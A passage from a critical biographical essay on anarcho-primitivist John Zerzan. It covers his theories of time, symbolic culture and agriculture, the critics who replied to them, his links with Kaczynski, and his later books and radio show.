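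These are poor examples. The Hopi and Pawnee grew maize and the Nuer herd cattle, so all three peoples had taken up the domestication that was supposed to strengthen the sense of time. The statement about Hopi is also false. Ekkehart Malotki's *Hopi Time*, a long study published the same year, documents the many ways Hopi speakers refer to time.

Zerzan argues that once people thought of time as something outside themselves, they also began to stand back from nature and could treat it as something to control. In his account, agriculture then produced a surplus that fed priests, who measured time, predicted events in the sky, and used their calendars to govern everyone else, as among the Maya. Christian monasteries later put daily life on a strict timetable, and in the fourteenth century the mechanical clock divided the day into identical units, which Zerzan considers the model for standardized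 parts and standardized work. The historian E.P. Thompson had described how industry changed people's use of time, and Zerzan answers that "it was time that did the industrializing".

This is a large change from 1977, when the Zerzans blamed employers. It is much harder to show that an idea caused the factory than that employers did, because employers had motives and left letters describing them.

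Zerzan thinks clock time "must have been at the heart" of the great fourteenth-century revolts in Flanders (1323 to 1328), France (1358) and England (1381). But he dates the general adoption of the sixty-minute hour to around 1345, well after the Flemish revolt had ended, and the English rebels had another grievance in a new poll tax. He even finds it "not inconceivable" that the Black Death was a bodily reaction to modern time. His account of Paris in July 1830 gives better evidence of hostility to clocks, because rebels there fired at the tower clocks in several places at once. Even if they hated clocks, it doesn't follow that clocks had created the monarchy they were overthrowing.

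He concludes that people can dissolve technological society only by "annulling time and history". He does not explain how anyone would do this.

### Two replies from Fifth Estate

Bob Brubaker, who had defended Zerzan over the refusal of work, answered in the same issue with *What Time Is It?* (1983). He valued the essay as an introduction to the subject but thought Zerzan's examples showed a different kind of time rather than the absence of time. He had raised this before publication, and Zerzan had sent him a passage from the political theorist John Gunnell, who held that primitive people neither perceive time nor have a concept of it. Brubaker pointed out that Gunnell also believed humans know reality only through symbols, which would mean that the direct experience Zerzan wanted to recover had never existed.

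David Watson, who wrote for the paper as George Bradford, replied at greater length that fall. He agreed that the clock was an instrument of domination. But he wrote that foragers have seasons and good and bad hours for hunting, and that Zerzan had not produced "a single, known human society" without time. Neanderthals buried their dead, so they presumably knew that they would die, and a creature that knows this has some sense of the future. Watson argued that one would have to go back before human beings to find a life without time.

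Watson also rejected the causal claim. He argued that calendars did not bring priests into being, though priests used them to rule, and that priests also needed force and other people's obedience. He wanted to end the rule of mechanical time but keep the older time of seasons, work and ceremony. He thought abolishing history as well would be dangerous, because people without memory could repeat their mistakes.

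This is the most damaging reply Zerzan received to the time essay, because Watson shared his hostility to civilization and had no wish to defend the factory. Zerzan answered in two short paragraphs. He called his argument a "conjecture/dream/hypothesis" and said that nobody, himself included, had adequately defined objective time. That concession is hard to reconcile with an essay that calls time the first lie of social life. He attributed the criticism to "conservative fears" and left the details to readers. He returned to the subject in 1994 and 2017, and *Time and Time Again* (2018) collects those two essays with the 1983 original.

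### Language, number, art and agriculture

The next essays extended the argument to the rest of what Zerzan calls symbolic culture: language, number, art, ritual and measured time. He thinks these come between people and direct experience. In "Language" (1984) he argued that language is the model of ideology and grew out of the earliest division of labor. In "Number" (1985) he treated counting as a way of imposing control, because it lets people ignore the differences between things. "The Case Against Art" (1986) started from the absence of art during humanity's first million years or so, and he took this to mean that people did not need it.

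In *Agriculture* (1988) Zerzan rejected farming itself. Peter Werbe of Fifth Estate, writing as E.B. Maple, explained in the introduction that time, language, number and art had separated people from nature in their minds, and that agriculture turned this separation into a way of life. He also complained that Zerzan wrote with great certainty even where his assertions did not seem entirely plausible.

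When readers objected to the language essay, Zerzan listed time, language, art, myth, religion, private property and the state as steps in a single progression, and asked whether it was enough to refuse "only the latter two or three". This was a good question for anarchists, who already rejected property and the state and rarely asked what had made them possible. But Zerzan assumed that each step led to the next. Language may well be necessary for a state, since officials have to give orders, but people also need it to organize a revolt.

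*Elements of Refusal* (1988) collected essays from more than a decade. Zerzan put the essays on origins first, beginning with time and ending with agriculture, and followed them with "Industrialism and Domestication" and the labor histories. Although he had written most of the labor material earlier, the book places the auto plants of the 1970s near the end of a story that begins in prehistory.

### Future Primitive

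The 1983 essay had not explained why early people lived without symbols. In the title essay of *Future Primitive*, his 1994 collection, Zerzan argues that they could have used symbols but chose not to. He relies on the archaeologists Thomas Wynn and John Gowlett, who studied what it takes to make a stone hand axe. The maker has to picture the finished shape in three dimensions, choose the right hammer, and strike at the right angle in the right order, adjusting along the way. Wynn thought this required the intelligence of a modern adult. Yet stone tools hardly changed for more than two million years. Zerzan finds it "very plausible" that people were intelligent enough to see they had no need of progress.

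He also changed his account of how it ended. In the revised account, division of labor grew too slowly for anyone to notice and opened "small fissures" in the community, and people turned to ritual and art to repair the loss. He still calls time "perhaps the first cultural imposition". But if symbols were a response to division of labor, they look more like an effect than a cause, and giving them up would not solve the original problem.

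Murray Bookchin, an anarchist who wanted an ecological society with advanced technology, ridiculed the idea of refusal. In *Social Anarchism or Lifestyle Anarchism*, Bookchin (1995) noted that *Homo habilis*, the early species that Zerzan credits with this intelligence, had a brain about half the size of a modern human's and probably could not pronounce syllables. He compared its supposed decision against speech to a monk's vow of silence.

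Zerzan defended this view in a later exchange with Andrew Flood, an Irish anarchist. He wrote that people were cooking with fire two million years ago and crossing open seas 800,000 years ago, while the evidence for symbolic culture "hardly goes back 40,000 years". This is a fair argument that intelligence came before art, but it doesn't show that people refused symbolic culture, since they can fail to invent something without deciding against it. His date was also too late, as engraved pieces of ochre from Blombos Cave in South Africa are more than 70,000 years old.

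Bookchin argued more broadly that Zerzan and other primitivists chose their hunter-gatherers selectively. Two adolescents buried at Sungir, in Russia, about 25,000 years ago had ivory spears and richly beaded clothing, which suggests that some families held high rank long before farming. The Yuquí of Bolivia lived entirely by foraging and kept hereditary slaves. Zerzan could answer that Sungir belongs to the period when he thinks division of labor and symbols were already spreading, and that the Yuquí appear to be descended from farmers who had slaves. But according to the anthropologist Edwin Wilmsen, whom Bookchin cites, the San of the Kalahari also farmed, herded and traded before colonial-era economic changes pushed them into poverty. Excluding the Yuquí because of their farming ancestors would therefore mean excluding the San, who are the best-known evidence for Zerzan's view.

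(Bob Black answered Bookchin in *Anarchy after Leftism*, and Watson, whom Bookchin had also attacked, did so in *Beyond Bookchin*.)

### How much the !Kung worked

That evidence comes mainly from Lee's study of the !Kung, a San people, around Dobe in Botswana. For four weeks in 1964, Lee recorded what the adults of one camp did each day. They spent about two and a half days a week getting food, working about six hours on each of those days. *What Hunters Do for a Living*, his 1968 paper, put the total at 12 to 19 hours a week.

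That figure counted only hunting and gathering. In his 1979 book *The !Kung San*, Lee added toolmaking, tool repair, and housework such as cooking and fetching firewood. The total rose to about 42 hours a week, roughly 44 for men and 40 for women, including about 17 hours spent getting food. People with full-time jobs also have to cook and clean, so the !Kung still seem to have had more free time, but the difference is smaller than the early figure suggests. Lee also revised his account of their health. Bookchin reports that they lived about thirty years on average, lost many infants and, according to Wilmsen, went hungry in lean seasons.

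Lee's figures partly support Zerzan's premise that life before agriculture was largely one of leisure, but they cover only one group over a short period, and that group had long been in contact with farmers and herders. The figures don't support his case against symbolic culture. The !Kung talk, tell stories, make music and hold healing dances. If they also lived without rulers, as Lee believed, then people can have language and ritual without domination. Zerzan could answer that the decline was gradual and had not gone far among the !Kung, but he would then need to explain why language led to kings in some places and not in others.

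### Population

In *Civilisation, Primitivism and Anarchism* (2004), Flood argued that even if foragers lived well, there are now far too many people to live as they did. Foragers typically need about ten square kilometers each, so Ireland could support about 7,000. Flood multiplied this by ten to be generous, which still left more than 98 percent of the island's five million people unsupported. He put the maximum for the whole earth at 100 million foragers, when the population was about 6 billion. He concluded that a world without agriculture would require mass death, whether or not primitivists wanted it.

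Zerzan replied that population is "more an effect than a cause". He argued that domestication had made it grow and that it "might come down fairly quickly" if people moved away from domestication, though he knew nobody who thought this could happen overnight. Flood answered in *Is primitivism realistic?* (2005) that, whatever had caused the growth, 6 billion people were alive and needed to eat. He also quoted Zerzan's remark to Jensen that "in a few decades there won't be much left to fight for", which leaves little time for a gradual decline.

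The arithmetic supports Flood. If every couple in the world had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and it would take about six generations, or 150 to 180 years, to get from 6 billion people to 100 million. There are now more than 8 billion. Zerzan's answer does avoid mass death, and birth rates have fallen in much of the world without force. But people would have to keep farming for most of two centuries, and he has not explained how they would live during that time or why they would then stop farming. His objection to planning a free society in advance makes it difficult for him to do so.

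Child mortality raises a further problem, because it helped keep forager populations small. Bookchin cites studies of skeletons indicating that about half of early humans died before age twenty. In *Future Primitive*, Zerzan listed health among the features of life before agriculture. In 2026 he told Eugene Weekly that hunter-gatherers had "a fairly obvious degree of infant mortality" and that he did not know whether it was avoidable. "It wasn't perfect," he said, and he saw no point in pretending otherwise. He also admitted that he would make a poor hunter-gatherer. He was then growing vegetables in his backyard, which he called "practicing domestication".

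## Books, journals, public attention and radio

Until the mid-1990s Zerzan published mainly in radical journals and with small presses, and he was little known outside anarchist circles. He reached a much larger audience in 1995, when The New York Times turned to him to explain the ideas of the Unabomber, who had not yet been identified.

### Two anthologies

Zerzan and Alice Carnes edited *Questioning Technology*, an anthology that Freedom Press published in 1988 and New Society reissued in 1991 with the subtitle *Tool, Toy or Tyrant?* It addressed whether people can separate a machine from the uses its owners make of it, a question Zerzan had argued over with Chris Dugan in 1982.

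He was the sole editor of *Against Civilization* (1999, enlarged in 2005), a collection of short extracts from a wide range of writers, including Rousseau, Freud, Adorno and Horkheimer, Marshall Sahlins and the Unabomber. The extracts begin with life outside civilization, move on to its arrival and its ills, and end with resistance to it, an order that follows Zerzan's own account of history. A Goodreads review picks out two of the less famous contributors. John Mohawk wrote that modern primitives are "absolutely sane and coherent people", and Rudolf Bahro wrote that everyone now comes into contact with about 100,000 chemicals.

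The selection shows that doubts about civilization are old and respectable, but many of the doubters would have rejected Zerzan's remedy. Freud thought civilization made people unhappy but that they could not live together without it, and Rousseau did not believe anyone could return to life before civilization.

### Fifth Estate and after

Fifth Estate's online index of Zerzan's work, *John Zerzan*, lists dozens of pieces. In introducing one of them, "The Refusal of Technology", Fifth Estate recalled that it had once shared the Situationists' hopes for a liberated technology, including cities on tracks that could roll to the seashore every day. Its staff had lost those hopes, but Zerzan still made them uneasy. "The Practical Marx", in which he judged Marx by his political dealings and not by his theories, caused "considerable controversy" among them. The introduction to "Agriculture" noted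 that nearly every Zerzan essay came with an introduction calling it "provocative".

The University of Oregon's archivists write that Zerzan broke with the paper's editors in the late 1980s. They give no reason, but a disagreement about agriculture was probably part of it. In the winter 1988–89 issue, Bob Brubaker argued that symbolism, not agriculture, had been at the center of primitive life, and that people who deal with nature through symbols do not destroy it. This challenged Zerzan's account, in which symbols separated people from nature and so prepared the way for farming. Zerzan replied that ceremonies are more pleasant to think about than "the ravages of agriculture", and added, "If we reach 'alarming' conclusions, then we do."

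The archivists say he began writing for *Anarchy: A Journal of Desire Armed* immediately afterward, and that he became a contributing editor and remained one through 2002. He seems to have had a connection to the journal already, since the introduction to "Agriculture" cites its summer 1987 issue as an example of how editors presented him. In Eugene he also helped produce *Green Anarchy*, a magazine that ended in 2008. His essay "Silence" closes a later collection of the magazine's best pieces.

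He returned to *Fifth Estate*, where he reviewed a 1993 edition of *Ishmael*, Daniel Quinn's novel about a gorilla who teaches a critique of civilization. He still writes for the paper and has since called it "an unparalleled source of new ideas".

### The Unabomber

Between 1978 and 1995 Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor living in the Montana woods, killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs. The FBI, which did not know who he was, called him the Unabomber. In late April 1995 The New York Times published parts of a letter from him. The Independent reported that he wrote that "the people we are out to get" were scientists and engineers, especially in computing and genetics, and that he promised to stop if a national periodical printed a much longer text. One of his bombs had killed Gilbert Murray of the California Forestry Association that week.

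According to Fleming (2024) in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, Kaczynski wrote as "we", a group of anarchists who wanted to break society into "very small, completely autonomous units". That is probably why the Times sent a reporter, Kenneth Noble, to see Zerzan, an anarchist in Oregon. Sherman quotes Zerzan's comments to Noble in *Anarchy in the USA*, a profile for The Believer. Zerzan said it was "kind of unfortunate" that such ideas needed "spectacular violence" to get into print, but he felt, perhaps wishfully, that they were "about to burst on the scene". Kaczynski's manifesto, "Industrial Society and Its Future", came out that September.

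The FBI had noticed the resemblance too. The Oregon archivists say Zerzan came to its attention in 1994 and became a central suspect.

The political theorist Sean Fleming examined whether Zerzan had influenced the manifesto. His 2021 study drew on Kaczynski's papers, including footnotes that Kaczynski had left out of the published text. Fleming traced the main ideas to the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman, and found that Kaczynski had not read Zerzan until after he sent the manifesto to the newspapers. In the 2024 article, Fleming says that Kaczynski had not even heard of Zerzan until after being arrested.

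That last point rests on Kaczynski's word, given in 2001, and writers sometimes hide their influences. Fleming acknowledges this but found nothing in the archive to contradict Kaczynski. The dates are better evidence, because Kaczynski had set out many of the manifesto's themes in an essay of the early 1970s, when Zerzan was still writing about unions. Sherman's suggestion that the two men drew on the same thinkers, including Heidegger, is also weak, because Kaczynski detested Heidegger. As for Kaczynski's influence on Zerzan, UnHerd quotes Fleming's description of Kaczynski as "the leader of a pack" of later anti-technology radicals, but Zerzan had published most of his theory before the manifesto appeared.

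### What Zerzan said about the bombs

In 2026 Zerzan told Eugene Weekly, "I don't advocate for sending bombs in the mail; never have." His 1995 essay on the Unabomber, which Fleming quotes, supports this. He wrote that mailing bombs is "too random", since it could easily kill children or mail carriers, and that "collateral harm is not justifiable".

His objection was narrower than the 2026 sentence suggests. He prefaced his point about collateral harm with "even if one granted the legitimacy" of terrorizing the architects of high technology, and did not say there whether he granted it. In the 2026 interview, he said he had never advocated mail bombs, but added, "Maybe it's somebody's way to go, but it's certainly not mine." He also remarked that Kaczynski was getting nowhere with analysis alone and "quite a bit somewhere" once he sent bombs, which he called the sad part. He said other opponents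 of technology had hidden under their beds when the story broke, whereas he had thought, "This is a marvelous opportunity!" He has consistently rejected the method for himself but declined to condemn it outright. He was clearer about a Mexican group that took up Kaczynski's example, expressing disapproval of it in a 2014 interview.

### The visits and the quarrel

After Kaczynski's arrest in April 1996, Zerzan wrote to him, and Fleming calls Zerzan one of Kaczynski's "staunchest defenders and closest confidants". Zerzan most likely first visited him in 1997 or early 1998, because Eugene Weekly's *From A to Zerzan* (2021) says he visited during the trial proceedings and again in prison. The Oregon archivists date the first visit to 1995, which cannot be right because they also place it after the arrest. They list Kaczynski as "convicted in 1995" too, though he pleaded guilty in 1998, so they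 seem to have attached one wrong year to the whole case.

The two men had less in common than either may have hoped. Kaczynski's idea of "oversocialization", the suppression of natural impulses by social rules, resembles what Zerzan calls domestication. But Kaczynski wanted to destroy only the industrial system. He mocked equality as a leftist concern and envisioned a revolution led by a small, committed group. Zerzan told Derrick Jensen in their *Enemy of the State* (1998) that anarchism means ending all forms of domination, including patriarchy, racism and homophobia.

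Zerzan and Kaczynski fell out over whether to focus on technology alone. In 2001 Kaczynski wrote that if Zerzan thought women's issues, gay rights and the rest were more important than technology, he should "leave the technology problem to the people who are serious about it". Zerzan answered in 2003 that there must always be "a fundamental criticism of any single-issue-ism", because forms of oppression are connected. Kaczynski later attacked anarcho-primitivism in an essay, and in a 2016 book told his followers to keep away from it. Zerzan held to his position, and in 2014 he spoke out against a group that, as Eugene Weekly put it, tried to inject transphobia into primitivism.

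Kaczynski had a practical point, since a movement with one goal is easier to hold together. But if Zerzan is right that domination began thousands of years before industry, most of it would remain after the machines were destroyed.

### Seattle

Late in 1999 protesters disrupted the World Trade Organization's meeting in Seattle. Some formed a black bloc, dressing in black and covering their faces so that the police could not tell them apart, and broke shop windows. According to the introduction to Zerzan's *Running on Emptiness*, reporters noticed that anarchists in Eugene were loudly supporting the rioters, and the city soon became "the anarchist capital of America". The television program *60 Minutes* visited the city.

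Eugene's anarchists had been active for years by then. Zerzan and Brenton Gicker described the scene for Fifth Estate in "Anarchy in Eugene". Its early center was Icky's Tea House, which was open from 1994 to 1997 in the city's poorest neighborhood and offered a library, bike repair and food for the homeless, nearly all of it free. Newspapers wanted a spokesman, and the Oregon archivists report that they called Zerzan the anarchists' "leader" and "guru", although he regards being represented as a humiliation.

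Sherman calls Zerzan "a lifelong pacifist", which is hard to reconcile with his support for such tactics. Zerzan defended them again in 2012, after the columnist Chris Hedges called black blocs "the cancer in Occupy", the movement against economic inequality that began in New York. Zerzan replied in Fifth Estate that attacks like this one were the reason so few anti-authoritarians had been interested in Occupy.

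### The later books

*Running on Emptiness* (2002) combined Zerzan's essays with memoir. John Brinker reviewed the book for Fifth Estate in 2003. He found the ideas worth discussing but complained that Zerzan aimed his talents at the people he had most in common with. Brinker wondered how much anarchists could gain if Zerzan "finally decided to join the conversation".

In *Twilight of the Machines* (2008), Zerzan turned to the state of modern life. He listed obesity, depression, chronic fatigue, mass shootings and drug-resistant tuberculosis, much as he and Paula Zerzan had listed vandalism and student loan defaults in 1976. Tuberculosis is far older than industry, so its return is better evidence for his remark about the "illusion of technological mastery" than for the claim that technology causes illness. Fifth Estate's *John Zerzan's Twilight of the Machines* (2009) called the book's denunciation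 of the present "resolutely nihilistic" but found a "beautiful and poetic vision" of unalienated life beneath it. City Lights promotes the book with a nearly cheerful passage about dire times that "may yet reveal invigorating new vistas". In *Why Hope?* (2015), Zerzan considered whether people can still resist.

*A People's History of Civilization* (2018) covers Zerzan's subjects in chronological order. It moves from the first farmers through the Bronze Age, when he finds credit and debt slavery already in use, to medieval revolts and the labor movement. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow were then challenging this kind of sequence. They argued that some large early settlements had no rulers, that some foragers had stricter ranks than farmers, and that some peoples took up farming and later dropped it. If they are right, agriculture made domination possible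 but not inevitable, and Zerzan needs another cause to explain why it arose where it did.

*When We Are Human* (2021) extends Zerzan's argument to what he calls the age of pandemics. In it, he writes that people risk being "completely dominated and domesticated by technology". He normally researched his books in the University of Oregon's library, sometimes seven days a week, but when Covid-19 closed it, he had to use the university's online database.

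In a 2022 article for Eugene Weekly, Zerzan rejected the theory that Covid-19 vaccines were a means of surveillance and control. He pointed out that smartphones and social media already served that purpose, and that the people spreading the theory used both. Former allies sent him hate mail over the article.

### Anarchy Radio

Zerzan hosts *Anarchy Radio*, an hour-long call-in show on KWVA 88.1 FM, the University of Oregon's student station, which also streams it. His website gives 2000 as the starting year, though its recordings go back only to 2006. Early in 2024, Zerzan announced on air that he was cutting the show to the second and fourth Tuesdays of the month, which he found more manageable at 80. Eugene Weekly still described it as weekly in 2026, probably repeating the older schedule.

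The show drew national attention once, in 2014, when the New York Daily News reported that Adam Lanza, who killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, had called in to the show a year before the shooting. The caller, who gave his name as Greg, talked for seven minutes about a pet chimpanzee that had mauled a woman. He said the animal had been civilized, not wild, and compared it to a teenage mall shooter. Zerzan told a local television station that he was upset to realize whom he had spoken to.

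Zerzan thinks technology separates people, yet he broadcasts this view over the internet and has appeared in a Netflix series about Kaczynski, which invites a charge of hypocrisy. His private habits are closer to his principles. Sherman found him writing mostly by hand and living without a credit card. He came closest to answering the charge in a 2021 interview with Eugene Weekly, though he was discussing survival rather than broadcasting. He said that technology carries "an ethos of control" and has kept people from exercising the skills they would need to provide for themselves. On that view, nobody can simply opt out, so using a microphone, like buying groceries, doesn't amount to admitting he is wrong. This is a reasonable defense of living in a technological society, but a weaker defense of the radio show, which he could stop tomorrow. To defend the show, he would have to argue that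 reaching listeners justifies using the technology.

### Artificial intelligence and the recent essays

Zerzan has written little about artificial intelligence because he treats it as the latest stage of a much older development. "Industrialism and Its Discontents", his 2013 essay on the Luddites, begins with *Frankenstein*. He notes that Victor Frankenstein and his creature both perish, whereas today's "cyborg/robot/Artificial Intelligence products do expect to be saved". In "Numb and Number", from about the same time, he extended his earlier argument against counting to algorithms that predict and control what people do. In 2014 he debated the transhumanist Zoltan Istvan at Stanford. Transhumanists hope to improve the human body through technology and perhaps even defeat death. Zerzan later criticized that hope in *Fifth Estate*, quoting a bioethicist who called it "the Rapture of the geeks".

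Zerzan's *What is Society?* (2026) mentions AI once. He cites the British writer Geoff Mulgan, who estimated in 1998 that a technology usually takes 50 to 60 years to spread through a society, and says, without giving figures, that personal computers, smartphones and AI have cut that time in half. He mainly argues that industry replaced communities with mass society and that digital technology has deepened the resulting isolation. He calls it "far from true" that technology is neutral or inevitable, and he sees "flickers of light" in new Luddite groups such as the Lamp Club in New York.

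In an earlier Fifth Estate essay, "Techno Madness", he described technology as "irreversible, directional, and cumulative". The two views are compatible if he means that people could have refused each step but find it very hard to undo one afterward. The new Luddites' task would then be much harder than refusal alone.

His other recent pieces for the paper include essays on plastic and the loss of home. In "Withdrawal & Re-Entry" he wrote that "withdrawal" may be the best word for the present, as people retreat into their little screens. In 1982 he had welcomed people withdrawing from work and voting as a sign that the system was failing. He was more encouraged in *Rewilding* (Zerzan, 2024), where he noted that National Public Radio had spent a sympathetic hour on Woniya Dawn Thibeault, who won a televised survival contest in the Arctic.

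### The memoir

Feral House, which had published several of Zerzan's books, announced his memoir as *The Education of an Anarchist*. The German bookseller jpc listed that edition at 238 pages, due on September 24, 2024. The book on sale in 2026 is *Often in the Right Place: The Education of an Anarchist*, published by El Sur Es América. Some listings still show a 2024 Feral House edition, probably based on the announcement. Fifth Estate, which reviewed the memoir in its summer 2026 issue, called it *The Education of an Eugene Anarchist* in Zerzan's author's note.

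According to the synopsis at Blackwell's, the earlier edition covers Catholic schools, the LSD parties known as Acid Tests, and encounters with Neal Cassady and Slavoj Žižek. In a combined profile and review, Eugene Weekly's writer found Zerzan less interested in explaining his ideology than in showing how a person might arrive at it. In one scene, at a talk Zerzan gave in Izmir, Turkey, in 2004, a well-known leftist sculptor asked why anyone would want a primitive life that was only about survival. Zerzan's friends asked in return why anyone would want a life of "working and watching TV", and the audience applauded.

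Their reply assumes the people choosing would survive the change. The same profile notes that many disabled people rely on technology to live. Zerzan's exception for vaccines suggests he would not deny them medicine now, but he has not explained what would happen to them in a society that could no longer make it.
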